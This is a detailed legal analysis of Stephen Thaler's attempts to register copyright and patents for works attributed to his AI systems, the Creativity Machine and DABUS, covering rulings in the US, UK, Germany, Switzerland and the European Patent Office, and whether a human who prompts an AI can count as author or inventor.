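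This is good evidence of what Congress meant but poor evidence that the rule suits current AI, because the commission assumed that a computer does only what a person directs it to do, and Thaler's case rested on the opposite assumption. The court left that problem to Congress. Thaler had argued that the rule would discourage people from building and using creative AI. Millett answered that machines do not respond to economic incentives and that people can still seek copyright in works they make with AI's help. Her answer does not address owners whose machines work alone, as Thaler said his did. She also declined to decide whether the Constitution requires a human author, because the statute settled the case.

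### Works made for hire

Abbott's best textual argument was that American copyright law already recognizes authors that are not human. Under the Copyright Act, if an employee creates something as part of the job, the employer counts as the author. The same applies to some commissioned works if both sides agree in writing. Companies and governments can therefore be authors. Thaler argued that "author" cannot then mean only a human, and that he was the author because the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee.

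The Review Board rejected Thaler's work-for-hire argument because he had no contract with the machine. Howell rejected it because the picture had never qualified for copyright, so there was no right for an employer to acquire. Millett pointed to the Act's wording, under which the employer "is considered the author". She read this to mean that the protection a human creator would have received passes instantly to whoever hired that person. The rule also applies only to an "original work of authorship", and authorship requires a human.

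Thaler kept up the argument in his last brief to the Supreme Court. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* reports that he cited another part of the Act, which recognises legal entities with US headquarters as authors. This shows that a company can legally be an author, but not that it can create a work without people. When a company holds the copyright in an employee's drawing, a person still made the drawing.

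Abbott's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to review the case, presents accession as an alternative basis for Thaler's ownership. The government replied that Thaler had not preserved this argument in the lower courts. It added that owning the machine might entitle him to the physical copies it makes, but that the Copyright Act treats owning an object as separate from owning the copyright. The UK Supreme Court had drawn a similar distinction in the DABUS case between physical things such as calves and ideas.

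### The argument Thaler made too late

In the district court, Thaler claimed for the first time that he was the author himself, as the person who built and ran the machine. He said that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". Howell refused to consider this claim because she was reviewing the Copyright Office's decision, and Thaler had told the office that the machine worked autonomously and that he claimed the copyright only as the machine's owner.

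On appeal, Thaler argued at length that making and using the machine made him the author. But Howell had found that he had waived this argument, and he challenged that finding in only one sentence of his opening brief, where he said that she had misunderstood the record. Millett held that this was not enough, so the D.C. Circuit never decided whether a person in Thaler's position can be an author.

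The design of the test case made this outcome likely. To get a ruling on machine authorship, Thaler had to deny that any human was the author, and that denial counted against him. He probably would not have won on the facts either. In a conversation reported in Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026), he said he had neither prompted the system nor edited the picture, which is hard to reconcile with having instructed and directed it.

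### The Supreme Court's refusal

Abbott filed the petition in October 2025. He argued that originality is the only essential requirement for copyright and that the Copyright Office was wrongly policing how people create things. He wrote that artists have always benefited from accidents, and that a ban on mechanical help, if applied consistently, would end copyright in many photographs. Sauer and colleagues replied that nobody in the photography cases Thaler cited had tried to register a picture with the camera as its sole author.

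Outside groups on both sides wanted a ruling. IPWatchdog describes a brief from university professors who supported Thaler, and another from the conservative group Phyllis Schlafly Eagles, which asked the Court to take the case and rule against him. SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* records that the government at first chose not to respond, but the Court requested a response and then denied the petition on 2 March 2026. California Insider reports that no justice dissented from the order, which was unsigned and gave no reasons.

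As with the patent petition in 2023, the denial leaves the lower court's decision in force but doesn't mean the Supreme Court agrees with it. Another appeals court could disagree, though none has accepted a non-human author. The Seventh Circuit has held that authors must be human, and the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim on behalf of a monkey that took photographs of itself.

### What people who use AI tools can register

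*Thaler v. Perlmutter* does not prevent people from copyrighting work they make with AI. Millett wrote that the author must be a human being, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". The court did not need to address how much that person must contribute.

Whether the U.S. Copyright Office will register an AI-generated picture depends on how much creative control a person had over the finished expression. Under its March 2023 guidance, someone who creatively selects or arranges AI-generated material may be able to register the result. The office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concluded that prompts alone are not enough. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. As Mayer Brown explains the report, prompts are instructions that convey ideas, and current tools give users too little control over how the system carries them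 out. The office tied this conclusion to the technology of the time, so it could change as the tools improve. By January 2025, the office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material.

Jason Allen is challenging this policy in federal court in Colorado. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a digital art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He made it with the image generator Midjourney, using more than 600 prompts, and named himself as the author. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, his application did not mention AI, but the Copyright Office already knew about the picture from the prize. It asked him to leave the Midjourney-generated parts out of his claim and refused registration when he declined.

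Allen sued in September 2024 and asked for judgment without a trial in August 2025. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Allen compares his use of AI to using a camera, while the office says he is claiming expression that Midjourney created. Allen's case is stronger than Thaler's because he can point to hundreds of decisions of his own. But while a photographer can largely predict the effect of changing the angle or lighting, someone who rewrites a prompt often cannot predict the result. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling by the third quarter of 2026. In July, Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) still described the claim as undecided, and no decision seems to have followed by early December.

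Other disputes raise the same issue. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports a suit filed in California in May 2026 over a work that an applicant named Sahni made with an AI tool. Brumfiel's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) describes a dispute over who, if anyone, owns Tung Tung Sahur, a popular internet character that came from seven prompts.

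### The British rule on computer-generated works

In Britain, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for the work as its author. With generative AI, this will usually be the person who enters the prompts, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. Thaler says he entered none, but he built and ran the system, so he would have a plausible claim to British copyright in "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". The machine would still not be the author. The rule resembles the legal fiction that Abbott told the US Senate he would accept for patents.

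The rule may not last. The UK is one of the few countries that protect such works, and Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* notes uncertainty about how the rule applies to generative AI. In a March 2026 report, the government said it intends to remove the protection because "copyright should focus on human creativity" (quoted in Artquest's *Copyright and AI progress*). It had also found little evidence that anyone relies on the rule, according to LexBlog. However, Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) explains that ministers deferred the change while they monitor developments, and section 9(3) appears to remain in force in late 2026.

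## Can the person behind the machine be named as the inventor instead?

Whether Thaler could be the inventor depends on what he contributed to the container and the beacon, and no court has established that. The British patent office had no power to investigate his factual claims. The UK Supreme Court therefore assumed they were true, and pointed out that nobody had investigated whether DABUS generated the inventions. The American judges also assumed Thaler's account was true, because they only had to decide whether a machine can be an "individual".

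### Did DABUS invent anything by itself?

Alexandra George, a legal scholar in Sydney, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher there, doubt it. In *Can AI invent?*, a 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they raised three technical objections, drawing on an article about DABUS that Thaler had published the year before.

Thaler gave DABUS a fairly small number of basic concepts to combine, including "container", "surface" and "fractal". George and Walsh suggest he may have included "fractal" because fractal shapes had already worked well in antennas and heat exchangers. If so, he supplied an important part of the idea before the machine started.

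George and Walsh also objected that a person guided the search. Thaler's article describes a human "mentor" who encouraged promising combinations and cut off poor ones. He wrote that the fractal container formed "largely through generative learning involving reward signalling by a mentor". Because the number of possible combinations is vast, George and Walsh considered this guidance critical to the invention.

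Finally, somebody had to interpret DABUS's output, which was a graph of linked concepts and its string of words about a fractal bottle, written in what Thaler called pidgin. He wrote that a mentor learns to understand such output through long experience with the system. The string mentions heat transfer, but not the interlocking walls or better grip that the patent application also describes. George and Walsh concluded that DABUS was probably a tool or, "at a stretch", a joint inventor with Thaler.

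Thaler gave a quite different account in a statement he filed with the British patent office in 2019. He said that DABUS had received only general training, that he had not built it to solve any particular problem, and that the machine itself had recognised the invention as new and important. He argued that a person who did the same after the same training would count as the inventor. He maintained this position in October 2024, when he told a Swiss court that DABUS had converted its chains of concepts into natural language, which he then gave to his attorneys. To show that nobody had set DABUS a problem, he cited the same 2021 article that George and Walsh had used against him.

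The two accounts are partly compatible. Perhaps nobody asked the machine for a bottle, but a person who rewards some ideas and discards others still guides it. If a mentor was rewarding concepts that mattered to people, it is harder to see how the machine alone could have recognised what was valuable. George and Walsh have the stronger case because their main evidence is Thaler's own description, although they report no tests of the system.

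These doubts concern DABUS. In 2022, George and Walsh thought all three objections also applied to other AI systems, but what AI systems can discover by late 2026 is a separate question.

### The second strategy

The facts that weaken DABUS's claim to be the inventor strengthen Thaler's. Several judges had hinted that he should name himself. In paragraph 52 of its 2023 judgment, the UK Supreme Court observed that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had said that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool". When Lord Kitchin asked at the hearing what would have happened if Thaler had named himself, the patent office's lawyer replied that the office would have done nothing, because it does not check. According to ITPro's *AI cannot be the inventor of patents, UK court rules*, Lord Justice Birss had remarked in 2021 that none of these problems would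 have arisen if Thaler "was not such an obsessive". The European board that decided J 8/20 had also left open the option of Thaler naming himself.

The project began to name Thaler as the inventor, at first as a fallback, but it did not adopt George and Walsh's account. It still maintained that DABUS had conceived the inventions, and argued that Thaler could be the inventor because he had caused DABUS to conceive them. This argument succeeded in Germany, where the wording of the application was decisive.

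### Germany

On 11 June 2024, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, in *DABUS* (2024), considered four ways of completing the application for the container:

- DABUS as the inventor, care of Thaler: refused, because only a natural person can be an inventor.
- No inventor: refused, because the law requires one even when an AI found the solution.
- Thaler as the inventor, with a note in the description that an AI called DABUS created the invention: refused, because the note casts doubt on whether Thaler is the inventor.
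- Thaler as the inventor, "which prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention" in the unofficial English translation: accepted.

The court accepted the last version because it presents DABUS as the means Thaler used. The reference to AI was legally irrelevant and did no harm.

German law requires only that an inventor's contribution significantly influenced the overall success. The contribution need not be inventive in itself. The court excluded only contributions that made no real difference to the solution and work done on someone else's instructions. It did not decide which roles are enough when an AI does most of the work. Making or owning the system might be enough, or the law might require a role closer to the invention, such as training the system, starting the search or choosing among the results.

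The Artificial Inventor Project summarises the ruling as holding that AI-generated inventions are patentable and that a person can be an invention's inventor just by causing it. Both statements go somewhat further than the court did. The court left open whether using AI could prevent an invention from counting as inventive. It also did not find that Thaler was the inventor, because German patent offices and courts do not check this when processing an application. Someone else claiming to be the inventor could still challenge him.

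The court also answered Abbott's argument from honesty. Applicants must tell the truth, but they can truthfully name a person whose contribution meets the German test even if they believe that an AI made the main contribution. This answer depends on there always being such a person, which the court accepted because, according to the research it cited, no system at the time searched for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. The less preparation AI systems need, the harder it will be to call the human contribution significant.

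### Switzerland

Thaler won a more favourable finding in Switzerland. In case B-2532/2024, decided on 26 June 2025, the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025) refused to let him name DABUS as the inventor or leave the inventor out. But it held that he had influenced DABUS enough to be the inventor himself, and ordered the patent office to continue examining the application on that basis.

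The patent office had argued that DABUS could not have made the invention without further human input, but it did not explain what input was necessary. The court called DABUS's autonomy questionable but did not rule on it, because the undisputed facts were enough to decide the case. Thaler had helped to provide the data and train the system. He had also received the finished solution, and the court found that he had recognised it as an invention he could protect.

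Recognition mattered because most of the legal scholars the court consulted regard the person who sees an AI's output and recognises a patentable invention in it as the inventor. The court found this view understandable, since patent law looks at the result rather than how it was reached, and people can patent things they discover by accident. Thaler had asked to be named because he owned DABUS, but the court was not persuaded, since paying for the means of invention does not make someone an inventor.

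The evidence that Thaler recognised the invention was thin. The court inferred it from his statement that he had passed DABUS's text to his attorneys. In Britain and at the European Patent Office, he was saying that the machine, rather than a person, had identified what was new and important.

Accounts of the ruling stressed different parts of it. The Federal Administrative Court titled its 2025 press release *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor*, and *Who can be an inventor?*, a report from the Swiss university USI, gave the answer "Not (yet) Artificial Intelligence". Readers of the headlines would have concluded that Thaler had lost. But the law firm Haug Partners, in *Swiss court signals more lenient approach to AI inventions*, considered the decision to accept Thaler much more consequential than the refusal to accept DABUS. The project lists the case among its successes, and the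 Swiss patent office did not appeal.

Thaler lost on whether a machine can be an inventor, which was the original purpose of the test cases, but he won the chance of a patent on something he says a machine invented. An owner of such a machine would care most about that. When the court divided the costs, it counted him as one-sixth successful because naming himself as the inventor had been only his third choice. He had to pay 3,500 of the 4,200 Swiss francs.

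### Britain, 2025

On 22 December 2023, two days after losing in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler named himself as the inventor in a pending British divisional application, which is one split off from an earlier application to keep its filing date. He attached an addendum stating that "A machine called 'DABUS' conceived of the present invention" and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". The patent office refused the application, and on 1 September 2025 Michael Tappin, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, dismissed his appeal in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025).

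One of Tappin's two reasons was that Thaler had filed the divisional too late. An applicant can file a divisional only while the earlier application is pending. Thaler's earlier application had named only DABUS, and the deadline for naming a valid inventor passed in June 2021. He filed the divisional in May 2022 and argued that the earlier application had remained pending until the patent office ruled on it later that month. Tappin held that it had lapsed automatically at the deadline, because otherwise applicants could gain time just by asking for a hearing. The divisional therefore lost its 2018 date, so the publication of the earlier application would very probably have prevented the invention from counting as new.

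The other reason was the statement that Thaler was the inventor, which Tappin found "obviously defective". The addendum clearly identified DABUS, not Thaler, as the actual deviser of the invention. Thaler said the Supreme Court's judgment had changed his understanding of the law, but Tappin replied that it had not changed what makes a person an inventor.

Abbott, who argued this part of the appeal, suggested that a person might qualify as the inventor by training the AI, causing it to generate the invention, owning it, or being the first person to appreciate its output. He cited the German and Swiss rulings. Tappin declined to decide what contribution is enough, and noted that those rulings applied different statutes. The High Court of Justice (2025) refused permission to appeal on 21 November 2025, in a second judgment under the same name. Thaler now argued that the inventor is whoever "caused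 something which had never been made before to be made". Tappin thought this argument had no real prospect of success, and the Court of Appeal also refused to hear the case.

Thaler complained that the court was treating him worse for being open about the AI. Tappin accepted that an applicant who kept quiet about it would have faced no objection, and said a duty to disclose AI-generated inventions might be worth considering. This supports Abbott's claim that applicants benefit from silence under the present rules. But in the addendum, Thaler went beyond disclosing the use of AI and in effect denied that he had done what the form said he had done.

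### The European Patent Office, 2026

Thaler made almost the same filing at the European Patent Office on the same day, and it failed on 5 February 2026 in decision T 0528/25. A technical board made that decision, although the project attributes it to the Legal Board of Appeal, which had decided J 8/20.

The EPO Boards of Appeal (2026) agreed with the German court that applicants can, in principle, name a person as the inventor of something developed with AI. Otherwise nobody could patent such inventions, even though the European Patent Convention does not exclude them. The board did not decide what the person must contribute. It dismissed the appeal because Thaler's documents were inconsistent. The form named him as the inventor, but the addendum presented DABUS as the inventor.

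Thaler's fallback versions also failed. In two of them, the addendum said that he "had caused" DABUS to conceive the invention, but it still credited the machine with conceiving it and recognising its novelty. Another used the exact German sentence that the Federal Court of Justice had accepted, but the board distinguished the German case because the forms were different. The German form is also meant for applicants who are the sole inventor, and Thaler's had stated expressly that the inventor was the applicant. The European form was for applicants who are not the sole inventor, so the added words left it unclear whether he was naming DABUS too.

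On 12 January 2026, Thaler submitted a form that gave only his own name. The board refused to consider it because it came too late. At an earlier hearing, the examiners had twice invited him to file a new version, and he had declined. The board acknowledged that the name-only form might solve the problem of naming an inventor, but other objections to the application remained unexamined. According to the blog Just Patent Law (2026), Thaler has already filed another divisional application, where he may be able to submit the name-only form in time.

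### One invention under different tests

Suppose a woman asks a general-purpose AI for a drinks container that is easier to hold and heats up faster. The AI replies with three complete designs. She sees that the one with a fractal wall would work well, changes nothing, and files a patent application naming herself as the inventor.

In Germany she would probably qualify. She started the search and chose among the results, and the Federal Court of Justice mentioned both as contributions that might be enough. She would not need an inventive idea of her own. She could also state that she prompted the AI to generate the design, as long as she did not say that the AI created it. The Swiss emphasis on recognising the invention would help her too, though Thaler had also supplied data and training, which she did not.

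The American test of conception is much harder for her to meet. US courts look for a specific solution in the inventor's mind, not "a general goal or research plan". Her request stated only a general goal. She had the complete design in mind only after reading the AI's output, so a court would probably find that she had learned of the invention rather than conceived it. Because the AI cannot be the inventor either, she could not get a valid patent.

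The US Patent and Trademark Office applies the same test in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025). The office withdrew its 2024 guidance, which had borrowed a test for joint inventorship. That test does not apply to someone working alone with an AI, because an AI is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. The office now compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, and says they may "generate ideas" while remaining tools of the person who conceived the invention.

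This guidance only partly helps the woman. The AI's contribution does not make it a rival inventor, but she must still have conceived the container. She could cite the passage on whether the person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", meaning every feature the patent would cover, since she knew them all once she had read the design. However, the office is stricter about new plant varieties, where the inventor must have helped to create the plant as well as recognised that it was unique. If the same reasoning applies to containers, she must have done more than recognise a good design.

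She might still receive a patent, because the office generally presumes that applicants have named the right inventor. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, attribute the new guidance to a change of administration rather than a change in the law, and say the office is encouraging examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents. But the guidance does not bind courts. If she sued a competitor for copying the container, the competitor could argue that she had not invented it, and the judge would apply existing precedents. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *USPTO publishes new inventorship guidance for AI assisted inventions*, therefore advises applicants to ensure that a human conceived each feature they claim.

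Filing abroad with the AI as the sole inventor would not help her either, because the office will not let a US application take its filing date from that foreign application.

Her claim to be the inventor would be stronger if she had thought of the fractal wall herself and used the AI to work out its dimensions. If George and Walsh are right, Thaler's role was closer to that than to what she actually did, because he supplied the concept "fractal", guided the search and interpreted the result. In that case, he might have had a plausible claim even under American law, but he had told the US patent office that artificial intelligence generated the invention.
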